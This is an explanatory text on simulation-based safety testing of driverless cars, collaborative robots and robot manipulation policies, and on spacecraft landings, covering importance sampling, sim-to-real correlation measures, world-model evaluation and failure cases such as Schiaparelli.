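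In the remaining 1 per cent of tests, a pedestrian crash enters the average with a weight of about 1 and pushes the estimate to more than fifty times the true rate. Over many tests the errors cancel out, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased, but a regulator who sees only one test will probably get a figure that is too low.

### Altering one driver at a time

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) applied importance sampling to motorway traffic. They built their traffic model from two collections of recorded driving, the larger covering 34.9 million miles by 2,842 vehicles in Ann Arbor. They kept only daylight driving at motorway speeds on dry roads, which left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

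For each situation, such as a certain speed and distance to the car ahead, the researchers counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, and 31 rates of acceleration or braking. Every second, each simulated driver picks an action at random, using the frequencies for its current situation.

Making all these drivers more dangerous at once would be a mistake. The weight of a run is the product of a ratio $p/q$ for every altered choice, and altering choices that have nothing to do with a crash only adds noise. Suppose each such alteration raises the average squared weight by 1 per cent. Twenty vehicles make 1,000 choices in 50 seconds, and $1.01^{1000}$ is about 21,000. The tester would therefore need roughly 21,000 times as many runs, which would cancel the benefit of the method. With only ten altered choices, the tester would need about 10 per cent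 more runs.

Feng and colleagues therefore alter at most one vehicle at a time, and only at dangerous moments. They defend this by pointing out that about 91.5 per cent of fatal injuries in American traffic crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes with only one or two vehicles. For each possible manoeuvre $u$ of each nearby vehicle, a program multiplies how often drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash:

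$$V(u) = p(u) \times P(\text{crash} \mid u).$$

It adds up these products for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the highest total, $C$. That vehicle then chooses its manoeuvre with probability

$$q(u) = \epsilon\,p(u) + (1-\epsilon)\frac{V(u)}{C}.$$

All other vehicles behave normally. If every total is zero, the program alters nobody. With invented numbers and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the calculation for one driver might look like this:

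| Manoeuvre | Normal probability | Chance of a crash | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 0.9989 | 0 | 0.499 | 2 |
| Brake hard | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.334 | 0.003 |
| Cut in | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.0006 |

The term with $\epsilon$ keeps every manoeuvre possible and prevents any single ratio from exceeding $1/\epsilon$.

Because the car under test is a black box, the program has to estimate the chance of a crash using a surrogate, which is a simple standard model of how cars drive. A poor surrogate makes the test less efficient but doesn't bias the result. If the real car has a weakness that the surrogate lacks, the program will seldom provoke it, and the tester may miss it, as with the pedestrian crash above.

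The group tested two simulated driving programs in runs of 400 metres and stopped when the estimate was precise to within 30 per cent. For the first program, plain simulation took 43.9 million runs and the altered simulation took 87,400, about 500 times fewer. The second program crashed less often, and the number of runs fell from 141 million to 23,200, about 6,000 times fewer. The first program was built on the same standard models as the surrogate, which should have made it easier to predict. The second had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, so the method did not depend on a close match between the program and the surrogate.

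In the altered traffic, the second program crashed in 4.6 per cent of runs. After weighting, its overall crash rate and its rates for each of five crash types agreed with those from plain simulation within the 30 per cent margin. This is a fairly loose check, but narrowing the margin to 10 per cent would have taken about nine times as many plain runs.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to work out the danger only for one car following another, and approximated other situations from that. For busier roads, the Michigan group wanted a neural network to learn when a simulated driver should do something dangerous. But such a network learns very slowly from ordinary driving, a problem Liu and Feng (2022) analyse mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

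A training program improves a network by averaging, over many recorded moments, the change in its weights that each moment suggests. Call this suggested change $X$. During uneventful driving, the suggestions are mostly noise and average out to zero. If $B$ is the set of safety-critical moments, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \mathbb{E}[X \cdot \mathbf{1}_B],$$

so the program can ignore every moment outside $B$ without changing the average. This removes a great deal of noise. If critical moments make up a share $\rho$ of the data and the suggestions are equally noisy everywhere, the variance with all the data is at least $1/\rho$ times the variance with critical moments alone. If one moment in a million is critical, a program that uses everything needs about a million times as much data to learn equally well.

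The theorem assumes that someone can identify the critical moments. Liu and Feng warn that the network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes. Even in a run that ends in a crash, the driving before anything went wrong may not be useful.

The *Nature* study's method, dense reinforcement learning, is based on this idea. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the researchers removed the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and kept moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. They used these moments to train the networks that control the simulated vehicles.

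The test vehicle was a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on an urban track at Mcity, the university's test site in Ann Arbor, and on a motorway track at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti. All the traffic around it was virtual. In *Development of an Integrated Augmented Reality Testing Environment* (2023), Liu explains how such a test works on the Ypsilanti track. A computer keeps the simulation synchronised with the real car so that virtual drivers can react to its movements. The computer can also add the virtual vehicles to the car's camera images. The test uses the car's real brakes, tyres and steering, but a collision with a virtual lorry causes no damage.

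The group reported that the method sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Michigan Engineering says it cuts test miles by 99.99 per cent, a factor of 10,000. These figures compare altered traffic with unaltered simulated traffic, so they measure how much faster the test produces a result. The accuracy of that result on real roads depends on the traffic model.

### The driving that data rarely contain

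A traffic model is least reliable for dangerous driving, because there are so few records of it. By the zero-failure formula, a type of lane change that never appears among 14,000 recorded ones could still make up as many as one in 4,700. A model that estimates probabilities only by counting records would give it a probability of zero, so it would occur in neither the plain nor the altered simulation, and the two would agree even though both were wrong.

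A wrong frequency is easier to correct than a missing behaviour. If testers learn that drivers run red lights twice as often as the model assumes, they can recalculate the weights of the stored runs without rerunning the simulations.

Small errors can also accumulate. Liu gives the example of a driverless car following a simulated human driver. If the model gets the leading driver's behaviour slightly wrong, the gap between the cars will be slightly wrong a moment later. The error grows with each step, until the simulation contains too few dangerously short gaps and the tester underestimates the accident rate. Liu proposes adjusting the model so that speeds and gaps over a long simulation match the recorded ones. This makes ordinary traffic more realistic, but it cannot add behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

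Crash statistics can fill part of this gap. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which simulated drivers occasionally and briefly overlook one of the six vehicles nearest to them. These lapses lead to red-light violations, dangerous cut-ins and conflicts at roundabouts. The researchers run the simulation, compare the frequency of each type of crash with real statistics, and raise or lower the probability of each kind of error by up to a factor of two. They repeat this until the frequencies match.

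This is a good but incomplete answer to the shortage of data on dangerous driving, because different mistakes can cause the same number of crashes. A driver who never looks and one who looks but brakes too late may each cause ten collisions, yet the second may leave a driverless car more room to avoid a crash. We can't tell from crash totals alone how often the car will meet each kind of driver.

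### Autoware's crash rate

In this traffic, simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. Liu, Wang and colleagues had calibrated the simulation to crash statistics, so the match mainly shows that the calibration worked. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), they present the match as confirmation that the simulation is realistic.

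The target crash rate may also be too low. It is an average for Michigan, while the simulated Mcity has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts in a small area. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes another Michigan traffic model, which reproduces the crash rate at a real roundabout. That rate was 1.21 crashes per 10,000 kilometres according to police reports, or about 65 times the Michigan average per mile. Real drivers would probably crash more often on streets like Mcity's than the simulated ones do.

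Liu and colleagues ran Autoware through about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the Michigan average for human drivers. A fairer comparison might reduce that factor considerably, but Autoware would still do much worse than people.

However, this was not a demanding test of importance sampling, because at that crash rate plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, which is manageable. For a car as safe as the average Michigan driver, plain simulation would need 33 million miles, and importance sampling would matter far more.

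The test was more useful for finding faults. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. At a junction, Autoware stopped during its own green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, a limitation already documented in its manual. Autoware also crashed repeatedly because it kept going when it had right of way, even when another driver was plainly not going to stop.

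The group then ran Autoware in a real Lincoln MKZ on the Mcity track, surrounded by virtual traffic. The crashes were similar to those in the simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but could not avoid it. In both tests, the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of the other vehicles instead of making it detect them. The crash rate therefore excludes crashes that would happen because Autoware failed to detect a vehicle or misjudged its position. Liu and colleagues name sensor data and human behaviour as the two main sources of the simulation gap in their work.

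A small test of a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software did include perception. The Tesla used its own sensors to detect a dummy car and a dummy child on moving robotic platforms, and it avoided a collision in all ten cases. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, the result would be consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

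### Generating failures with neural networks

The Michigan method requires someone to decide in advance how to measure danger. Generative models can instead learn from simulated failures what leads to a crash, and then produce more examples. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) tried this on a simulated car that crosses a junction while another car approaches. They disturbed each run with errors in the car's measurements of the other car's position and speed at 23 moments.

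A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible sample remains. Here each sample was a complete series of measurement errors. The researchers simulated a batch of runs, selected the 10% that came closest to a collision, and trained the model on the errors in those runs. The model then generated new errors, which produced runs that came closer still. The researchers repeated the process until the model stopped improving.

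To check the results, the researchers also ran plain simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. They compared the diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that shifts a bell-shaped distribution towards failures. Coverage, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much a method reproduces of the variety among crashes in the plain simulations.

| Direction of the other car | Crash rate, plain simulation | Crash rate, cross-entropy | Crash rate, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion |
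|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 0% | 21% | – | 0.80 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| East | 0.0092% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| North | 0.076% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.48 | 0.90 |

For a car coming from the south, plain simulation produced 1,028 crashes in 707 million runs. After 16 hours of training on one graphics card, the diffusion model produced a crash in about one in five runs, while the cross-entropy method found none. For a car coming from the north, the cross-entropy method produced crashes more often than the diffusion model but missed much more of the variety of crashes, so a tester who looked only at the number of crashes would have chosen the wrong method.

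These crashes do not yet add up to a crash rate. To weight them, a tester needs $q(x)$, the probability with which the model generates each sample, and this is hard to calculate for a diffusion model. Normalizing flows, another kind of generative model, make it easy. A flow turns a simple random quantity $z$ into a sample $x$ by a reversible formula, so a program can work backwards from $x$ to $z$ and calculate

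$$q(x) = q_0(z)\left|\frac{dz}{dx}\right|,$$

where $q_0$ is the known distribution of $z$. If the formula is $x = 2z$, for example, it spreads the samples over twice the range and halves their density. With many variables, a determinant takes the place of the derivative.

*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) searches for failures among the values of $z$ instead of $x$. If a system can fail in two different ways, a simple distribution over $x$ may place many samples in the safe region between them. Sampling over $z$ matched the two failure regions more closely. It also performed better in simulations of car racing and of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows in a related approach.

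Researchers can also train flows on real failures, though there may be very few of them. In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained on so little data can fit noise instead of real patterns. They developed a method to limit this and used it to study Southwest Airlines' 2022 scheduling crisis.

A generative model can still miss a type of failure. For example, the diffusion model's coverage was 0.43 for cars from the west. Wang and colleagues could measure coverage only because they had plain simulations for comparison. If a car crashed once in a billion runs, collecting 1,000 crashes for the same check would take about a trillion runs.

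## Robots near people: three methods compared, and simulators checked against real trials

A robot that hands someone a tool has to come close enough for both to hold it, whereas designers of driverless cars try to keep the car away from people. A successful handover depends on grip, friction and how hard the person pulls, which are all difficult to simulate. But a handover takes only about a minute, so researchers can repeat it on a real robot and measure how wrong their simulator is.

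### One handover, three methods

BERT 2, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, is a humanoid torso with two arms that helps a person assemble a table. When the person signals, it picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. It then uses sensors to check whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The robot lets go if all three checks succeed in time and otherwise keeps hold of the leg.

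*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examines this task with a model checker, a simulator and trials with people. The researchers apply all three methods to the same requirement. If the results disagree, they look for the cause and correct whichever model is wrong. Their main requirement was a minimum success rate, set at 95 per cent for a factory and 60 per cent for a research laboratory.

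The researchers wrote the formal model by hand for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. It had about 300 lines in nine modules: the robot, the person, the person's gaze, pull and hand position, a sensor for each of these three, and a clock. The first version had 42,960 states, and PRISM took 37 seconds to build it and 0.2 seconds to check the success rate. To keep the model this small, the researchers left out speeds and distances, so they could not use it to check rules such as the speed limit for the robot's hand near a person. They also assumed that the person always did everything right.

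The simulator ran the robot's real control code with a simulated head and hand, and took about 69 seconds per handover. In the trials, ten volunteers each practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, then made ten handovers. Eight of the ten studied or worked in robotics, so the trials cover cooperative, trained users and provide little evidence about anyone else.

### Scripts for a simulated person

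Purely random inputs test such a robot poorly because it does nothing until someone activates it. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) therefore borrowed a method from microchip design, in which engineers measure which situations their tests have reached and then generate tests for the rest. For BERT 2, each test is a script for the simulated person. A program first chooses a sequence of actions, such as activating the robot, waiting and looking at the object, and then fills in details such as the angle of the person's head.

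In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), the same researchers compared three ways of choosing actions to test the robot's 212 statements of Python code. They generated 100 scripts at random and another 100 that were random except that the person always activated the robot. For each of the last four scripts, they modelled the handover in a model checker and used it to find a path to a particular situation, such as all three sensor checks succeeding. They then used the person's actions along that path as the script.

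Each requirement had a monitor, a small program that checked for violations but could do so only if the relevant situation arose. None of the 200 random scripts tested the requirement that the robot release the object if all three checks succeed, because the three checks never succeeded together. The four scripts from the model checker triggered every monitor, and in one of them the robot's hand hit the person at more than the permitted 250 millimetres per second.

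Random scripts still found a case that the others missed, in which the robot closed its hand while the person's hand was within 5 centimetres. This happened in two of the first 100 random scripts. The model checker's scripts were based on a person who follows the handover procedure, which makes such intrusions less likely.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues also listed 20 combinations of human behaviour and robot response that correct code could produce. A further 100 random scripts reached only seven of them, and in 55 of those scripts nobody activated the robot. Adding 340 tests from the model checker covered all 20. Here formal methods improved the simulation testing by identifying situations that random tests would rarely reach, although they proved nothing about the real code.

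### How 100 per cent became 88

Webster and colleagues obtained five estimates of the success rate, in this order:

| Method | Handovers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model checker, with guessed sensor errors | All paths in the model | 99.9995% |
| Simulator | 100 | 80% |
| Real robot with ten people | 100 | 88% |
| Simulator after corrections | 500 | 87.8% |
| Model checker after corrections | All paths in the model | 88.0% |

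The first two estimates disagreed mainly because the simulated robot often dropped the leg, which could not happen in the formal model. To find out which was closer to the truth, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, and it dropped the leg three times. The simulated robot had dropped it too often because the simulator used placeholder values for properties such as weight and materials, so the researchers replaced these with more realistic ones.

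The formal model had a less obvious fault. In the trials, the pressure sensor failed to detect a pull in 7 of 98 handovers, and the hand-position tracker failed in 3 of 98. When the researchers entered these rates into the model, its success rate stayed at almost 100 per cent.

The model allowed the robot to keep taking new readings for up to 100 seconds, with an independent chance of error each time. If each of the three sensors is right 95 per cent of the time, as originally guessed, all three are right together in 86 per cent of rounds, and the chance that this never happens in six rounds is less than 1 in 100,000. In the model, later readings therefore corrected almost every sensor error. As with the taxiing aircraft, the model treated errors as independent when they were not, since a person who pulls too gently may do so throughout the handover. The researchers had measured how many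 handovers failed rather than how many readings were wrong.

They changed the model so that each sensor gave one verdict per handover, and added the chance of a dropped leg and of a software crash. The result is simply a product:

$$0.998 \times 0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 = 0.880.$$

The factors are the chances that the software runs, the pressure sensor works, the position tracking works and the grip holds. All but the first come from the trials that the model was supposed to corroborate, so its result was almost certain to match theirs. The researchers had also adjusted the simulator to match the failures in the trials. They summarise the three final figures as 87.9 per cent, plus or minus 0.1, but this range measures only how closely they had matched the models to the trials. If the 100 trials were independent, 88 successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 80 to 93 per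 cent. That range is still narrow enough to conclude that the robot meets the laboratory standard and misses the factory one.

The comparison was more valuable for the mistakes it exposed than for the final agreement. It also revealed a fault that had not appeared in the trials. In one of the 500 simulated handovers, the control code crashed while waiting for the motion-planning software. If this happens in 0.2 per cent of real handovers, there is an 82 per cent chance that it will not occur in 100 trials. The crash may have been a side effect of running the simulation on a busy computer, but the researchers included it in the formal model as a precaution.

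Each method also had gaps that the others only partly filled. One requirement was that the robot not release the object if the person was not ready. PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that the robot would meet this requirement, but the model assumed that people always behaved correctly and that sensors never mistook an unready person for a ready one. The trials could not test that assumption because the volunteers were always ready.

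The robot's hand also had to stay below 250 millimetres per second within 10 centimetres of a person. In the 2015 simulations, the robot broke this rule in 98 of the 100 unrestricted random tests. In the later 500 simulations, the person and the robot never came that close, so the rule was not tested. In the real trials, the robot obeyed the rule in all 90 handovers that tested it.

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) distinguish two meanings of "corroborate". The weaker, which they attribute to the BERT 2 study, is that two results are consistent. The stronger, which they take from the philosopher Karl Popper, is that someone has tried to refute a result and failed. For BERT 2, a stronger test would be to predict the success rate with distracted or untrained people, then run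 the trials without first adjusting the models.

### Robots without a program to read

BERT 2's control code was short, and its steps came in a known order. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Roboticists call such a network a policy. One policy, OpenVLA, has 7 billion parameters. No particular line of code makes the robot let go of an object, so researchers cannot reduce the program to nine small modules as they did for BERT 2.

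Engineers cannot list all the situations either. The instruction may be any sentence, including one with spelling mistakes, and the camera may show any room. It is also unclear what to require of the robot, because, as Leahy and colleagues point out, behaviour that people find obviously reasonable is very difficult to write down as requirements. A robot told to close a laptop should first remove a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard, but an engineer is unlikely to have written a rule for this.

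Researchers therefore run the policy many times and count successes. *X2Real* (2026) notes that real trials automatically include sensor noise, delays and the physics of contact, but laboratories have too few robots to compare every version of a policy this way. Simulation is much quicker, and researchers test whether its results can be trusted by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots.

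### SIMPLER and the measurement of agreement

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for policies trained on real robots. They compared six policies on one type of robot and three on another, in about 1,500 test runs. These are the results for picking up a drink can, with 75 real attempts per policy:

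| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, after 15% of its training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, at the start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, $r$, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Here $r$ is 0.976, even though the simulated success rate for the best policy is 21 points too low. A simulator that reported exactly half of every real success rate would still have an $r$ of 1.

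Li and colleagues added a measure called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy $i$, it takes the worst mistake the simulator makes in ordering that policy against another, measured by the difference between their real success rates $R$:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\}.$$

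In the table, the simulator reverses the order of the top three policies. The worst ranking errors are 6.7 points for each version of RT-1 and 5.3 for RT-2-X, so the MMRV is $(0.067 + 0.067 + 0.053)/6 = 0.031$. This low score is appropriate because, with 75 attempts each, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Over three tasks, $r$ averaged 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056.

The rankings also held when the simulated physics was wrong. The researchers varied the weight of the can from 10 to 80 grams and the friction of the robot's fingers by a factor of eight. The MMRV did not change, although the changes moved individual success rates by up to 15 per cent. A simulator with the wrong friction can therefore still rank two policies correctly even if its success rates for both are wrong.

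One experiment came close to the stronger kind of corroboration, because the simulator predicted which of two policies would be affected more by a change that nobody had yet tried on the real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base's success rate ranged from 0 to 29 per cent depending on the colour of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X was less sensitive. When the researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29 per cent to 0, and RT-1-X's fell from 76 per cent to 52.

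### Newer policies in the same simulators

A simulator that agrees well with real trials for one set of policies may not do so for the next. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent policies on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The researchers varied the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of instructions and the objects. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

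The averages hide large differences. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the researchers reworded the instructions. When they changed the lighting and image quality, its ranking had no correlation with the ranking from real trials, and it placed the policy that did best in those trials fourth. The real ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had only five real runs per task under each type of change, or about 45 over nine tasks. A success rate of 50 per cent from 45 runs has a standard error of about 7 points, so two similar policies could swap places by chance.

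*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) also tested SIMPLER's software, using five policies and 3,876 runs. The simulated results had a Kendall correlation of 0.60 with published real-robot results. With five policies and no ties, that means the simulator put eight of the ten pairs in the same order as the real results. That may be good enough to discard weak designs early, but a developer choosing between the best two would still need real trials.

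Some researchers try to make simulated results match real ones more closely by recreating a specific room in the simulator. In *PolaRiS* (2025), users scan the robot, the objects and their surroundings to create the simulated scene. *DREAM* (2026) compares three kinds of policy on two tasks in a reconstructed scene and reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real results. The simulator ranked the policies in the correct order on both tasks, and no simulated success rate was higher than the real one. Each correct ranking is limited evidence, because a random ordering of three policies would be right one time in six.

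### Testing robots inside generated video

Building simulated objects by hand is slow, and cloth and liquids are especially difficult. A video world model avoids this work. It is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's intended movements, much like the generative simulators for driverless cars. The policy receives an image and outputs a movement, the world model generates the resulting image, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a person or another AI model judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

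Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that an early version of their world model preserved the ranking of policies and imitated arm movements well, but was less accurate at simulating how objects respond to the robot. Google DeepMind ran a much larger test in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), with eight versions of a policy, five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. Its world model ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

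The DeepMind researchers also edited the starting images to add toys, change the background or replace the object the robot had to handle. They then built matching scenes in the laboratory. For their best policy, the world model correctly predicted that extra toys would matter least and an unfamiliar object most, and its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones.

Correlations reported in 2026 are often higher. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.989 across different tasks and environments, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies in 540 evaluations, with an MMRV of only 0.002. In the second study, however, the world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never had to respond to a generated image. The result shows that the model can predict the consequences of given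 actions, but it does not show how a policy would behave if an early image were slightly wrong.

When the policy does respond to each image, small faults in the world model can affect how policies rank. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies on 17 tasks in five world models. With a fast setting for generating images, Octo ranked above OpenVLA in some of the world models, the reverse of their real order.

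Predicted success rates are sometimes too low and sometimes too high. DeepMind's were too low, while *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that its models made tasks too easy. That study was small, with five real and eleven simulated runs of each task for each of three policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports overestimates for some tasks and underestimates for others. No single correction factor would work in all these cases. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), describes the results as useful for ranking policies even though predicted and real rates do not always match.

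### Where the gap comes from

Contact magnifies small errors. Moving a simulated car by 2 millimetres makes no difference to the traffic, but a gripper that far out of place may knock a can over instead of grasping it, which changes everything afterwards. *R2S-Eval* (2026) found that movements recorded on a real robot could fail in simulation because of small errors in the objects' starting positions. Similarly, when Li and colleagues replayed a recorded grasp, the simulated arm missed the can until they adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints.

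A video world model contains no explicit equations for contact. In one of DeepMind's videos, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Each of the company's tests lasted only eight seconds, which left little time for errors to accumulate but excluded longer tasks.

Appearance matters because a policy may depend on details that a person would ignore, such as the colour of the robot's arm. When Li and colleagues matched the simulated drawers to the real ones but left the robot's original colours, the ranking did not improve. It improved only when they matched the background, the drawers and the robot together. They suspect that inconsistencies between parts of a scene can cause a policy to make errors.

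People are harder to measure than objects. Webster and colleagues first assumed that a person would pull the table leg with at least 5 newtons of force. The recordings showed that some volunteers had pulled too gently for the sensor, but not exactly how hard, so they lowered the minimum by trial and error until the simulated failure rate roughly matched the real one. The resulting minimum of 1 newton was fitted to ten mostly expert users and may be wrong for a tired factory worker or someone with weak hands.

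### A better policy is not necessarily a safe one

A simulator that reports success rates of 50 and 60 per cent for two policies may still be adequate for choosing between them when the real rates are 70 and 80, because it ranks them correctly. Li and colleagues designed SIMPLER for such comparisons and explicitly did not intend it to replace real trials. A regulator certifying a robot has to know whether its failure rate is below a fixed limit, and an error of 20 points is far too large for that. A correct ranking is not enough either, because the best of five policies may still be dangerous.

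Some methods of improving the correlation are unsuitable for certification. *R2S-Eval* compared six policies with 20 real and 200 simulated trials per task, but trained one copy of each policy on real data and another on simulated data. This method can show which design learns best, but it does not test the network that will control the real robot.

Counting successes is also the wrong way to measure safety, because a robot can complete a task unsafely. DeepMind used its world model to search for unsafe behaviour and found that its robot, when told to close a laptop, closed it with scissors inside. A test that only checked whether the laptop was closed would count this as a success. In another scene, the researchers told the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. They reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. As in other forms of falsification,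 the failures are worth fixing even if the world model cannot reliably estimate how often they would occur.

Researchers can correct a simulator's average if they have some real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) asks how a few real trials and many simulated ones can together give a valid confidence interval for real performance. A standard statistical approach is to run $n$ situations both ways, with real results $Y_i$ and simulated results $S_i$, and many more in simulation only. If the average of the larger set is $\bar{S}$, the estimate is

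$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{S} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - S_i).$$

The last term removes the simulator's average error. The gain in precision depends on how often the simulated and real results agree in the same situation, and a high correlation between policies does not measure this. If a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of real trials, 100 real trials alone give a standard error of 4 points. If the simulator is wrong in 10 per cent of situations, with false successes and false failures equally common, adding unlimited simulated runs reduces the standard error only to about 3.2 points. Halving it from 4 points to 2 would require the simulator to be wrong in at most 4 per cent of situations.

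The correction is almost useless for rare injuries. It takes about 30,000 handovers without an injury to show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot hurts someone in fewer than one in 10,000. BERT 2's simulator could run that many in 24 days on one computer. But 100 real trials would probably include no injuries whether the true rate was one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, so they could not show which rate the simulator should have produced.

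## Schiaparelli, Starliner and Hakuto-R: failures that simulation did not reveal

Researchers could correct BERT 2's simulator because they had 100 real handovers to compare it with. A team landing a spacecraft on Mars gets one real trial, the mission itself. Between 2016 and 2023, two landers crashed and a crew capsule failed to reach the International Space Station because of faults that simulation had not revealed. The simulator for ESA's Schiaparelli lander modeled the parachute incorrectly. Test runs for Boeing's Starliner capsule stopped too early, and simulations for ispace's Hakuto-R lander left out terrain on its route.

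### One landing and thousands of simulated ones

Mars has 38 per cent of Earth's gravity, and its air is about 1 per cent as dense. Engineers can test a parachute in a wind tunnel and a radar in the field, but they cannot reproduce Martian gravity, air and terrain together for a capsule that arrives at nearly 6 kilometres per second. Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* concludes that Mars projects must therefore rely heavily on simulation, and describes the simulator NASA used for the rover Curiosity, which landed in August 2012.

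The simulator modelled 14 bodies, including the parachute, the heat shield and the rover. For each run, it used random values for 682 uncertain quantities, such as the capsule's exact path on arrival and the state of the atmosphere. It simulated the whole descent and recorded more than 4,800 results. Engineers compared the spread of results with the design limits. For example, the capsule could safely turn at up to 120 degrees per second under its parachute. The peak rate averaged 53 degrees per second in the simulated descents and was 69 in the real one. Curiosity landed 2.4 kilometres from its target, closer than about three quarters of the 8,001 simulated landings.

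Even if all 8,001 runs had ended safely, they would have shown only that the failure rate on the simulated Mars was below about 1 in 2,700. The real descent differed from the simulations in places. High in the atmosphere, the capsule slowed so quickly that one phase was shorter than in any simulated run, though this did no harm.

An error in the gravity model could have been more serious. The rover's software slightly overestimated gravity at the landing site, so Curiosity touched down about 0.1 metres per second more slowly than the planned 0.75. An equal error in the other direction would have brought it to the 0.85 limit. The simulator also used a simple gravity model, although a more detailed one was available, and Way acknowledges the team had not fully appreciated the risk.

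NASA's Mars programme requires at least two complete simulators for each landing, according to *DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing* (Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell, 2018). *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018) explains that engineers also had to certify every model in the simulation for the rover Perseverance. Perseverance landed safely in 2021.

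### Schiaparelli: a wrong model

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to demonstrate a Mars landing before a larger mission. It crashed on 19 October 2016. ESA's inspector general chaired the inquiry, whose members included a NASA engineer. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, gives the sequence of events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys, and the capsule soon swings faster than its motion sensor can measure |
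| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and measures distances correctly |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar data, although they conflict with the motion data |
| 14:46:49 | The capsule releases its parachute |
| 14:46:51 | The braking engines start |
| 14:46:54 | The engines stop at an altitude of about 3.7 kilometres |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

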